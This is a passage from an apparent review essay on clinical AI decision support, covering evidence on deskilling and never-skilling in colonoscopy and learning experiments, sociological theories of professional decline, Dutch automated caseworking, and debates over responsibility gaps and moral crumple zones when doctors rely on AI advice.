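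Endoscopists' detection without the software did not decline. Those whose adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before the software arrived kept improving in unassisted examinations, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. Good endoscopists may have learned from the software, which is the carry-over effect that Sutton and colleagues described. But three years of ordinary practice can also improve skills and could hide a loss caused by the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a favourable editorial, notes that the study excluded beginners and that the team included developers of the software.

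A later exchange of letters exposed a more serious weakness in the Japanese study, whose matching may not have made the patients comparable. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that endoscopists in the study had found more large adenomas and invasive cancers without the software, and suggested that it might distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura reported 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a prompt would rarely have decided whether an endoscopist saw one, and Okumura thought that unrecorded differences between the patients were the more likely cause. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but if it is right, the study's reassuring result on deskilling is less secure too.

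*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that comes closest to replicating the Polish study. Yuichi Mori worked on both. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were less experienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies. The table shows how often each group found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

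| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced group while it was on. Neither group's unassisted performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists, because those with low rates had done few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the software was removed, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower odds is outside that interval, so a loss of that size is unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

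Both results may be right. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the software is gone, which would fit a loss of effort better than a loss of ability. The measures also differ. The Polish fall in detection did not extend to advanced adenomas, so the missed growths may have been mostly small, and the Norwegian count excluded growths under 5 mm.

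Sánchez, whose review found only the Polish study, rated it an early signal that does not establish lasting loss of skill. The Norwegian and Japanese results make lasting loss among experienced endoscopists look even less likely. None of the three studies followed experts who used the software in every examination for many years, which is the situation Bainbridge's argument is about.

### Learning with an assistant

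The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without it. In a 2026 trial at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Those given an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments. If scores followed a bell curve, an average engineer from the AI group would have scored below roughly three-quarters of the other group. Engineers with the assistant did not finish the task significantly faster.

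The engineers in the trial were professionals, but the library was new to them, so the trial is evidence of never-skilling and does not show that AI made them worse at programming they had already mastered. Recordings of their screens suggested that engineers who used the assistant to build their understanding learned about as much as usual, while those who handed it the work learned less.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reported randomised trials with 1,222 participants on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but when they later worked alone, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* puts the loss at about 0.42 standard deviations and reports that it was concentrated among participants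 who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

The finding on persistence shows that effort can fall after the aid has gone. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Some of the participants' poor performance may therefore reflect unwillingness to struggle rather than inability to solve the problems. In the short run this is less alarming than losing a skill, but it could prevent learners from acquiring one, since people learn difficult skills by persisting with problems they cannot yet solve.

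Unlike experiments that found harm, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that an AI assistant helped students learn. Some students had access to the assistant during a study session, and all were then tested without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, but excluding rule-breakers still left a benefit of between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mainly to students who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

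How people use an assistant may therefore matter more than whether they have one. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers randomised access to AI but let participants choose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated learners who would have learned more anyway. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but the people who asked may have been those who found the puzzles hard.

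*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines the question over a longer period, using the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to two elite competitions. The researchers think these competitions, which prohibit AI, select people who have used it to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The records cannot show that AI caused the slower progress.

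Supervisors may not notice never-skilling as it happens. In the puzzle study, people's performance with AI overstated what they could later do alone. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists also looked much better with the software than they did before or after, and a hospital that monitored only their assisted results would have thought they had improved. Pedersen and colleagues found no harm to these endoscopists' skills, but all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the study provides little evidence about doctors who learn with the software from the start.

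Evidence on mis-skilling is the thinnest of all. Greengrass points to doctors who abandoned a correct judgment after receiving wrong advice. This is an error of commission, and it would show mis-skilling only if the doctors later repeated the error on their own. Some AI-written material could, however, teach people the wrong lessons. Sánchez describes a study in which clinical experts assessed illness scripts that GPT-4 had written for 184 diseases. They judged 56% good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. A student who learned from all of them would pick up some false beliefs and would be less likely than an expert to notice which ones.

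### The calculator objection

Losing a skill is not always bad. Few people who rely on calculators want their mental arithmetic back, a comparison Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make in a letter about the Polish study. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and direct their attention elsewhere, which they call "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning each image could spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter.

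The Polish study does not show this happening already, although van de Sande and colleagues say it does. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure what the endoscopists did with any attention they saved, and detection of advanced adenomas, where better judgment might have helped, did not improve.

The objection is stronger as a claim about results. In the Polish figures, no amount of AI use made up for the loss of skill, because even assisted detection was below the original rate. Randomised trials suggest that the software normally does better than that. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which it raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Suppose it had raised the Polish rate from 28.4% to 36.5% when on, while unassisted detection still fell to 22.4%. The centres would then have come out ahead if

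36.5a + 22.4(1 − a) > 28.4

which holds when the software is available in more than about 43% of examinations. A hospital that used it in nearly all of them would find many more adenomas despite substantial deskilling. Somebody who cares only about the number of adenomas found should accept that trade.

Calculators are almost always available, work as well on unusual sums as on ordinary ones, and are so reliable that hardly anyone needs to check them. The comparison with calculators depends on these features, which decision-support systems often lack.

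Systems can disappear for reasons unrelated to their quality. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had automated its clients' fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of assets such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they could no longer do the work properly themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running. This is a single case, but it shows deskilling after years of reliance, which the colonoscopy studies were too short to detect. An interruption matters more in work that cannot be postponed, such as an endoscopic examination already under way, than in asset calculations, which can usually wait.

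Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on unusual cases. In the Norwegian trial, 13% of patients had inflammatory bowel disease, in which early cancerous changes can look different. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the software may miss these changes because of its training data. An endoscopist who has stopped searching unprompted could then miss them too. Bainbridge foresaw a version of this problem, in which automation takes over the easy parts of a job and can make the hard parts harder because people no longer get practice from the easy ones.

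People also need skill to judge the system. In the checking calculation, lost skill lowers d, the chance that a check catches an error, so checking becomes less worthwhile even for someone willing to do it. Human skill is valuable because people and software often miss different things. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, NHS readers working unaided caught most of the cancers that the AI missed. If such readers lost that ability, nobody would catch those cancers at screening.

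Researchers usually judge software by comparing doctors who use it with doctors who do not. If the doctors working without it have become less careful because they use it on other days, the comparison will overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier trials. In their data, the software looks beneficial when compared with unassisted work after its introduction, but not when compared with the detection rate before it.

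Keeping human skills is only a partial answer, because some systems use more information than any person could follow. Bainbridge observed that an operator who must check such a computer's decisions in real time has "an impossible task". A hospital might then do better to monitor results, for example by recording cancers that appear after a clear examination. But these cancers can take years to emerge. In response to the Polish study, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was concerned that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it.

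The calculator objection is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks in which a system is dependable, its failures are obvious and people can wait for it to be repaired. It is less convincing when people need the skill to notice the system's errors, and less convincing for never-skilling than for deskilling. People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and Greengrass predicts the same for doctors who have relied on AI. If that is right, a hospital whose doctors trained before the software arrived could recover fairly quickly if it lost the software, while one whose doctors had always used it would have to train them from the beginning, perhaps with nobody left to teach them.

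## De-professionalisation and the standing of professional judgement

Deskilling happens to a person, while de-professionalisation happens to an occupation when it loses its distinctive expertise, its discretion or its authority over its own work. Endoscopists could therefore keep all their skills and still lose control of their work. In the Italian argument, Palazzani overlooks this possibility by writing of "de-skilling or de-professionalization" as if the two words meant the same thing.

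Professionals can lose their skill and their authority over decisions separately. A hospital might require an experienced cardiologist to admit every patient whose computed risk score is above a threshold and send everyone else home. The cardiologist can still assess chest pain as well as ever, but no longer has any discretion over who is admitted. At another hospital, a doctor who has forgotten how to assess chest pain might copy the software's answer into the notes and sign it. This doctor keeps full authority, and the hospital and the patient still treat the answer as the doctor's decision.

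The two losses need different remedies. Practice with the software switched off might help the doctor who copies its answers, but the cardiologist needs a change in hospital policy. Each loss can also lead to the other. A cardiologist who never decides will get out of practice, and an occupation whose members add nothing to the software's answers will struggle to justify its authority.

### Rival theories of professional decline

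Sociologists debated the decline of the professions long before hospitals used machine learning. In the 1960s, many expected most occupations to become professions. Marie Haug proposed the opposite in 1973 and reviewed the evidence 15 years later in *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization* (Haug, 1988). She judged a profession by its monopoly of specialised knowledge, its autonomy at work and its authority over clients, and she considered computers the greatest threat to the monopoly. She wrote that once medical knowledge is codified, what matters may be "who knows the technique for extracting it from computer memory".

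Much of Haug's evidence came from changes unrelated to computers. Better-educated patients were questioning their doctors more. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, had set how long a hospital stay it would pay for, and outside reviewers were checking whether admissions were appropriate. Haug found considerable support for the hypothesis but not enough to accept it with confidence, and suggested looking again in about 2009. Anyone who blames AI for doctors' loss of discretion today would need to rule out these older causes.

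In 1973, Martin Oppenheimer argued that professionals were undergoing "proletarianisation", or becoming more like other workers, because more of them worked for organisations they did not control. Rosen (1999) objects in *Proletarianizing Lives* that professionals have always sold their labour, and cites the sociologist Eliot Freidson's finding that they are usually employed rather than self-employed.

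John McKinlay applied the idea of proletarianisation to medicine, where corporations increasingly owned the equipment, employed the doctors and regarded the patients as their own clients. Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, doubted that the word "proletarian" suited doctors, whose average income rose from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, an increase even after inflation. But pay does not settle the question, because a well-paid radiologist may still have to work in the way an employer's software requires.

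In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) attributed the loss of skill to employers' wish for control and cheap labour. Braverman's main example was Frederick Taylor, an engineer who experimented on metal cutting for 26 years from 1880. A machinist at a lathe had to weigh at least 12 variables, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine. Taylor reduced the results of 30,000 to 50,000 tests to a "slide rule" that gave the best combination, and machinists then had to follow instructions derived from it instead of their own experience.

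Managers had collected the workers' knowledge, reserved the planning for themselves and used their monopoly on that knowledge to control each step of the job. Braverman called the central idea "the separation of conception from execution" and argued that managers would divide up mental work in the same way. Taylor said openly that the system would reach its full potential only when almost all the machines were run by less able and therefore cheaper men.

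Taylor's slide rule resembled a decision-support system that the worker could not overrule. Braverman described employers redesigning jobs to need less skill, whereas Bainbridge worried about operators losing skills through lack of practice, a loss their employers did not want. A hospital could do what Braverman described by hiring somebody less qualified for the next vacancy, without any of its doctors forgetting anything.

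Freidson thought professions were better protected than Haug and McKinlay believed. In Wolinsky's account of Freidson's theory, a profession's autonomy is a legal privilege, which it wins by persuading the public that its members are skilled and trustworthy. Freidson replied to Haug that new medical knowledge replaces whatever the public has learned, and that doctors decide what computers store and know how to interpret the output. He replied to McKinlay that individual doctors may lose autonomy while the profession keeps it, because their orders come only from other doctors.

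*The system of professions*, an article on Andrew Abbott's work, describes his theory that professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning control over a type of problem that their expertise can solve. A new technology can weaken one profession's control over its work or create work that no profession yet controls.

Suppose software learns to read mammograms about as well as a radiologist. None of these writers discussed that case, but their theories suggest different outcomes.

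| Theory | Likely result for radiologists |
|---|---|
| Haug: deprofessionalisation | Patients and other staff consult the software directly and defer to radiologists less. |
| Oppenheimer: proletarianisation | Radiologists go on reading images, but as employees whose pace and methods the hospital sets. |
| Braverman: managerial control | The hospital splits up the job and gives most of it to cheaper staff who follow the software. |
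| Freidson: professional dominance | Senior radiologists decide how to use the software, and ordinary radiologists follow their rules. |
| Abbott: competition for jurisdiction | Radiologists compete with other occupations for the work that the software has changed, and may gain some. |

Recent survey data give some support to Freidson and Abbott. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians. More than 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. Yet nearly half strongly opposed letting patients use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician. Doctors are adopting AI while trying to remain between it and the patient. They may have good medical reasons for this, so their opposition does not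 prove that they are protecting their territory.

Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* reports on another 2026 survey, in which 42% of patients said they frequently or very frequently brought AI-generated information to appointments. This is closer to what Haug expected. But 59% said clinicians welcomed the material or engaged with it, and a doctor who explains what a chatbot got wrong may lose some of the monopoly on knowledge without losing any authority.

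Freidson's reply to Haug also looks weaker now than it did in 1984. Doctors do not decide most of what goes into a general-purpose language model, and patients need less help to interpret an answer in plain English than a list of search results. But doctors still set many of the standards for their own work, such as the target that US professional societies chose for adenoma detection.

Freidson distinguishes between the doctor and the profession. Under his theory, the profession would keep its autonomy if a committee of senior radiologists approved a system and required every other radiologist to obey it. That would not satisfy someone who wants the doctor treating a patient to have meaningful control.

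### How Dutch caseworkers lost their discretion

The Dutch student grants system shows how officials can lose discretion to software. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials once judged whether each applicant was talented enough and poor enough for a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. They could also be unfair. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a grant after seeing the student arrive by car.

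The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, initially for tasks such as storing records and printing decisions. To print decisions from a template, it had to sort them into standard categories. With these categories, it could standardise the assessment, and then the information students had to supply. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

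A 1986 law set out the assessment process in great detail. Clerks then typed in the students' forms, the computer decided each case, and a person looked at it only if the student objected. By 2002, students were generally entering their own data, and the clerks were disappearing too.

The officials pressing the button had nominal control, which is formal authority over a decision without the attention, skill, time or power to change it. In Bovens and Zouridis's account, this happened because the organisation standardised the work until there was almost nothing left to judge, and more vigilant officials would not have changed that. Palazzani describes a different cause, in which the computer's advice becomes so good that people stop paying attention.

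Discretion passed to lawyers and software designers, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant and how to turn them into algorithms. An administrative court rejected one of their interpretations, which concerned students' travel expenses. A designer's misreading of a rule can affect every applicant, whereas an official's affects only the cases that official handles. The designer's misreading may be easier to find and correct, however, because it is the same in every case. Bovens and Zouridis were concerned that nobody had settled who should check the designers or to whom the designers should answer.

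Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning, and a public prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case. From 1990, cameras recorded most offences and a computer sent out fixed penalties. The new law no longer let prosecutors lower a fine when a driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing.

Automation also brought benefits. An automated decision does not depend on whether an official looks out of the window to see if an applicant has a car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which decisions were legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. Someone who cares mainly about equal treatment might reasonably prefer the new system, provided that people with unusual cases can still reach a human with the power to help them.

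Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of legal cases, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change similarly. Laws that require officials to weigh competing interests are harder to program than "if this, then that" rules, which gives those officials' judgment some protection from automation. Machine learning may reduce this protection, because nobody has to write the rules out. Designers would still make choices, such as which past decisions the system learns from, but a court would find these harder to review than a written rule.

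The grants officials may also have been easier to displace than doctors would be. They had no licence that reserved the work for them, whereas medicine has the legal protection that Freidson considered essential. The case fits Braverman's theory better, since the people who processed applications no longer decided how to assess them. It gives less support to Haug, because students did not gain control of the officials' expertise.

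### Cheaper expertise for more people

Richard and Daniel Susskind, who write about the future of the professions, see much of this change as an opportunity. In their view, society relied on professions because expertise was scarce and mostly in experts' heads. Many people cannot afford a good lawyer or easily see a good doctor. If software can provide expertise cheaply, the Susskinds argue, society should spread it as widely as possible, even if the professions lose their special position. A nurse could then use AI to handle a case that once needed a doctor, and a tenant could write a legal letter without a lawyer.

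This argument compares assisted care with what people would otherwise receive, which is often nothing. In an invented example, doctors treat 90% of cases correctly but can see only 60 of every 100 patients. Nurses using software treat 80% correctly and can see all 100. The doctors treat 54 patients correctly and six wrongly, while the nurses treat 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. If correct treatment brings one unit of benefit and wrong treatment does h units of harm, the nurses do more good when

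80 − 20h > 54 − 6h

which holds if h is below about 1.9. The less expert service is better unless a mistake does nearly twice as much harm as correct treatment does good. For advice about a rash this condition may often hold. For surgery it may not.

There are also reasons to be suspicious when professionals defend their own authority. Freidson thought autonomy had made medicine insular and given it a "self-deceiving vision" of how reliable its knowledge was. *Theories at the Crossroads* (Hafferty, 1988) discusses an article in the American Medical Association's journal in which Reed and Evans urged resistance to deprofessionalisation because it was "undesirable for the society". They may have been right, but the Association represents doctors, who would lose most from deprofessionalisation.

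It is less clear whether AI lets less-trained people take over expert work. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026), a review focused on orthopaedics, reports that AI improves performance mostly among junior doctors and learners. In one study it cites, radiology residents using an AI tool to score lung disease made significantly fewer errors, and their agreement with one another was 22% higher. These residents were already qualified doctors, so the study cannot show what a nurse or a patient could do with the tool.

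Nurses seem to use AI more for documentation than to take over doctors' decisions. In a 2026 survey reported in eMarketer's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*, 37% used it for documentation and 13% for clinical decision support. Nearly half had received no training in using AI at work. Among those who used it, 83% said its answers were rarely or only sometimes accurate enough to use without double-checking. A nurse who must check an answer needs some of the expertise the software was supposed to supply.

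### Moral judgement and trust

The argument for access treats expertise largely as a supply of correct answers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of another loss, "moral deskilling". On this view, people learn good moral judgement through practice, so those who delegate hard choices to machines may lose the ability or never acquire it. For example, a caseworker who never has to decide when a rule is unfair may stop noticing the people it treats unfairly.

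In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) explain why such judgement could matter even when a system makes no factual mistake. Their main examples are military, but they think the argument also applies to medicine. A targeting system might correctly identify a person as an enemy combatant whom soldiers may lawfully attack, yet miss a moral reason not to attack. A person with good practical judgement sees what the situation calls for without working through a set of rules.

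Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can codify this ability, since developers would probably have built it into machines if they could. This reason is unconvincing, because developers have often automated tasks they could not automate before. Their better reason is that a designer cannot foresee every fact that might bear on a decision to use lethal force. The same is true of decisions about benefits or medical treatment.

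The Dutch examples show that discretion leaves room for both good and bad moral judgement. A prosecutor fairly reduced a fine because a sign was missing, but an official unfairly gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew. Defenders of discretion therefore need to show that professionals usually exercise it well. The case for moral deskilling is a philosophical argument by analogy with other skills, and the evidence that experienced doctors lose even technical skills is mixed.

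The Italian committee's main concern about replacing doctors was the relationship with the patient. The Vatican's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025) similarly warns that AI's success could gradually lead people to treat medicine as just a way of curing disease and forget that it is also "a deep human relation of care". A clinic that judged doctors only by their accuracy could make this mistake even if its diagnoses improved.

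Doctors can lose authority over patients without losing their trust. Haug described patients becoming less deferential well before modern AI, and the writers Haug cited disagreed about whether this was bad. Edward Shorter feared that doctors would lose the placebo effect that comes from a patient's faith in them, while Bernie Siegel believed that patients heal faster when they take part in decisions. Physicians today are divided about whether AI will help or harm their relationship with patients. In the American Medical Association's survey, 38% expected it to help and 34% expected it to do harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*.

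AI could improve the doctor-patient relationship by giving doctors more time. Oettl and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 238 physicians either used one of two AI note-taking tools or worked as usual. One tool reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while the other made no significant difference. Physicians using either tool did better on measures related to burnout. Patients would benefit from the time saved only if doctors could spend it on longer conversations. The proletarianisation theorists would point out that an employer might use it to schedule more appointments.

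### Where the next experts come from

An occupation can lose expertise even if its current experts keep their skills. Junior lawyers, programmers and doctors learn partly by doing routine work for their seniors. If software does that work more cheaply, employers have less reason to hire juniors or to give them the tasks from which they learn. Never-skilling would then affect the whole occupation, not only the individuals who rely too much on an assistant.

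The effect would take years to appear. Suppose an occupation hires 40 juniors a year, each of whom becomes an expert after ten years and retires 25 years later. It has 40 × 25 = 1,000 experts. If employers halve their hiring, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for ten years, because people hired earlier are still completing their training. It then falls by 20 a year for 25 years, until 500 remain.

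Fewer experts might be enough if AI let each one do twice as much, but no single employer has a strong reason to find out in time whether this is so. A firm that stops training juniors saves money immediately and can hope to hire experts trained by other firms. If most firms do this, all of them will eventually face a shortage.

Oettl and colleagues are optimistic about AI in medicine and think trainees can learn by reviewing its suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. They argue that worries about deskilling are legitimate only when a task is completely automated. The Dutch officials are a counterexample in the case of discretion, which they lost while still formally approving each decision. Even Oettl and colleagues consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

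Tapani Rinta-Kahila, whose study of accountants found that they lost skills after years of automation, expects AI to take over basic tasks that early-career professionals used to do. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Rinta-Kahila warns that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well, and that accounting and law could have the same problem. This is a forecast, and the accountants in the study had used ordinary automation rather than AI.

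Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a survey in which 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The company sells decision-support software, and these figures do not show whether clinicians' skills have declined.

The American Medical Association's survey results suggest that doctors worry about skill loss mainly in other people. Of the physicians surveyed, 88% had some concern about skill loss and 70% were worried about current students and residents, but only 28% were worried about themselves (35% among early-career doctors). The physicians may be right that trainees are at greater risk, since the experiments found clearer harm to learning than to established skills. They may also be overconfident about their own skills, because a doctor who always has the software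 switched on has little opportunity to notice a decline.

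## Responsibility when the advice comes from a machine

Palazzani's third claim is that professionals who rely on good advice become less responsible for the decisions they sign. This claim is harder to test than the claims about attention and skill because "responsible" has several meanings, and a doctor can become less responsible in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a manufacturer updates its polyp-detection software, and the new version stops marking a certain kind of flat growth. An endoscopist who trusts the software misses one of these growths, and it turns into a cancer. The manufacturer and the endoscopist both helped cause the late diagnosis, so both are causally responsible for it. Some researchers try to measure causal responsibility using entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty. Being causally responsible does not imply having done wrong, because moral blame depends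 on what people knew and could have done. The endoscopist may deserve blame if they had stopped searching, but perhaps not if a careful colleague would have missed the growth too.

The patient will want to know why nobody found the growth earlier, and the endoscopist has a duty to explain, even if blameless. The hospital and the manufacturer have a forward-looking duty to stop the same thing happening to other patients. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty. It often follows blame, but the law can make a hospital pay for an employee's negligence even when its managers did nothing wrong.

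Decisions are harder to justify when they rely on software that nobody can interpret. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes this problem in Britain's NHS. As software becomes more accurate, doctors may understand less about how it reaches its results, but must still justify their decisions. A statutory "duty of candour" also requires healthcare organisations to be open with patients after harm. The endoscopist can tell the patient that the software marked nothing, but cannot explain why.

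### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, meaning that they can predict and influence its behaviour. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually has such control. But nobody writes the rules that a learning machine follows, and its behaviour can change if it keeps learning in use. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

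Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that act on their own. With decision support, a human makes the final decision, so a responsibility gap is less likely. The endoscopist cannot predict which tissue the software will mark but can still examine all the tissue. A gap arises only if the human could not reasonably have caught the error. The experiment in which experienced NHS readers overlooked cancers that the software had not marked suggests that this can happen. It seems unfair to blame one person for a mistake that most competent people would make in the same position.

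Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue against filling the responsibility gap by blaming the software, because they think moral responsibility requires self-awareness as well as autonomy. On their view, a responsible agent must be able to recognise an action as its own, and punishing something that cannot do so would convey no message to anyone. Society can still suspend, reprogram or ban a dangerous system, but only as a precaution. Some philosophers dispute the self-awareness requirement. Verdicchio and Perin also cite a practical worry, independent of that requirement, that blaming the software could excuse the people who built it or chose to use it.

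Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias's gap is only one of several. They distinguished four:

- In a culpability gap, something that looks like wrongdoing has occurred, but nobody deserves the blame.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people who made a decision cannot explain it to those it affects, or even to themselves.
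- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from the public bodies that decide about them.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The missed growth could involve more than one of the four gaps. Better explanations from the software might help the endoscopist answer the patient's questions, but they would not show who, if anyone, was at fault. Compensation would help the patient but would not close any of the gaps. The Dutch student grants system had something close to a public accountability gap, because nobody had decided who its designers should answer to. The Italian committee's original worry about falling attention best fits the active responsibility gap, which can exist before anything goes wrong.

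### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure, in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. They made serious mistakes, but they were in the position Bainbridge had described, taking over without warning from automation that had left them little practice. The person closest to an accident has often done something wrong, which makes it easy to overlook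 others who had more power to prevent it.

A responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for a harm although it seems that somebody should, is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, in which somebody answers for a harm they could not control. Trying to prevent one can cause the other. If a hospital makes doctors answer for everything the software gets wrong, there is no gap on paper, but the doctors become a crumple zone. A law that excuses every doctor who follows approved software removes the crumple zone but leaves a gap, unless the hospital or the manufacturer answers instead.

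The public seems inclined to blame the doctor when AI advice causes harm. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who reported that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers thought responsibility shifted "unduly" to physicians because people believe physicians control how the technology is used. Some doctors also hold the clinician responsible. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents held the clinician solely responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and none held the developer solely responsible.

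The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, warned in a 2026 report that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, this is because the law does not clearly define AI systems as "products", which makes product liability law hard to apply to them. The Society's reading of the law may still be right, though it has a financial interest in moving claims from doctors to developers.

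### Whether existing duties are enough

Some philosophers doubt that AI creates any special responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ordinary ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals more about doctors' existing obligations than about AI.

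Medicine offers the sceptics good analogies. Few doctors could explain the chemistry of a blood test, but they are responsible for knowing when to order one and for questioning a result that does not fit the patient. If a doctor prescribes a well-tested drug with due care and the patient has a rare and unforeseeable reaction, no one is to blame, and most people would call the harm bad luck rather than a gap in responsibility. The same could be true of a cancer that both a careful endoscopist and a well-tested system missed.

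This is a good answer to the fear of a culpability gap, because not every harm needs somebody to blame. It is less convincing about the other gaps. A blood test gives the doctor one fact to interpret, whereas diagnostic software may supply the interpretation itself. A doctor who cannot examine the software's reasoning then has less to tell the patient. A duty to check every result also achieves little if people cannot sustain the attention it requires. Doctors can fulfil their old duties only if hospitals give them the necessary time, training and information.

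Another proposal is for doctors to take responsibility voluntarily. In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, Wiliński and Ranisch accept that doctors may not be morally responsible for an AI system's errors in the traditional sense. They argue that doctors can, and perhaps should, assume responsibility anyway, as an extension of what they already owe their patients. Parents do something similar when they apologise and pay for a window their child has broken. In their view, the doctor must have the relevant expertise, and the responsibility must fit the doctor's professional duties.

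The patient would then have somebody to explain the error, apologise and arrange treatment. But a doctor who takes on these duties does not become blameworthy for the original error, because nobody can choose after the event to have been at fault. Wiliński and Ranisch acknowledge the danger that doctors will become scapegoats. That danger would grow if employers came to expect doctors to volunteer. Taking responsibility also requires expertise, and if Palazzani is right about skill, doctors who relied most on the software might eventually know too little to take responsibility for its results.

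### Whether people feel less responsible

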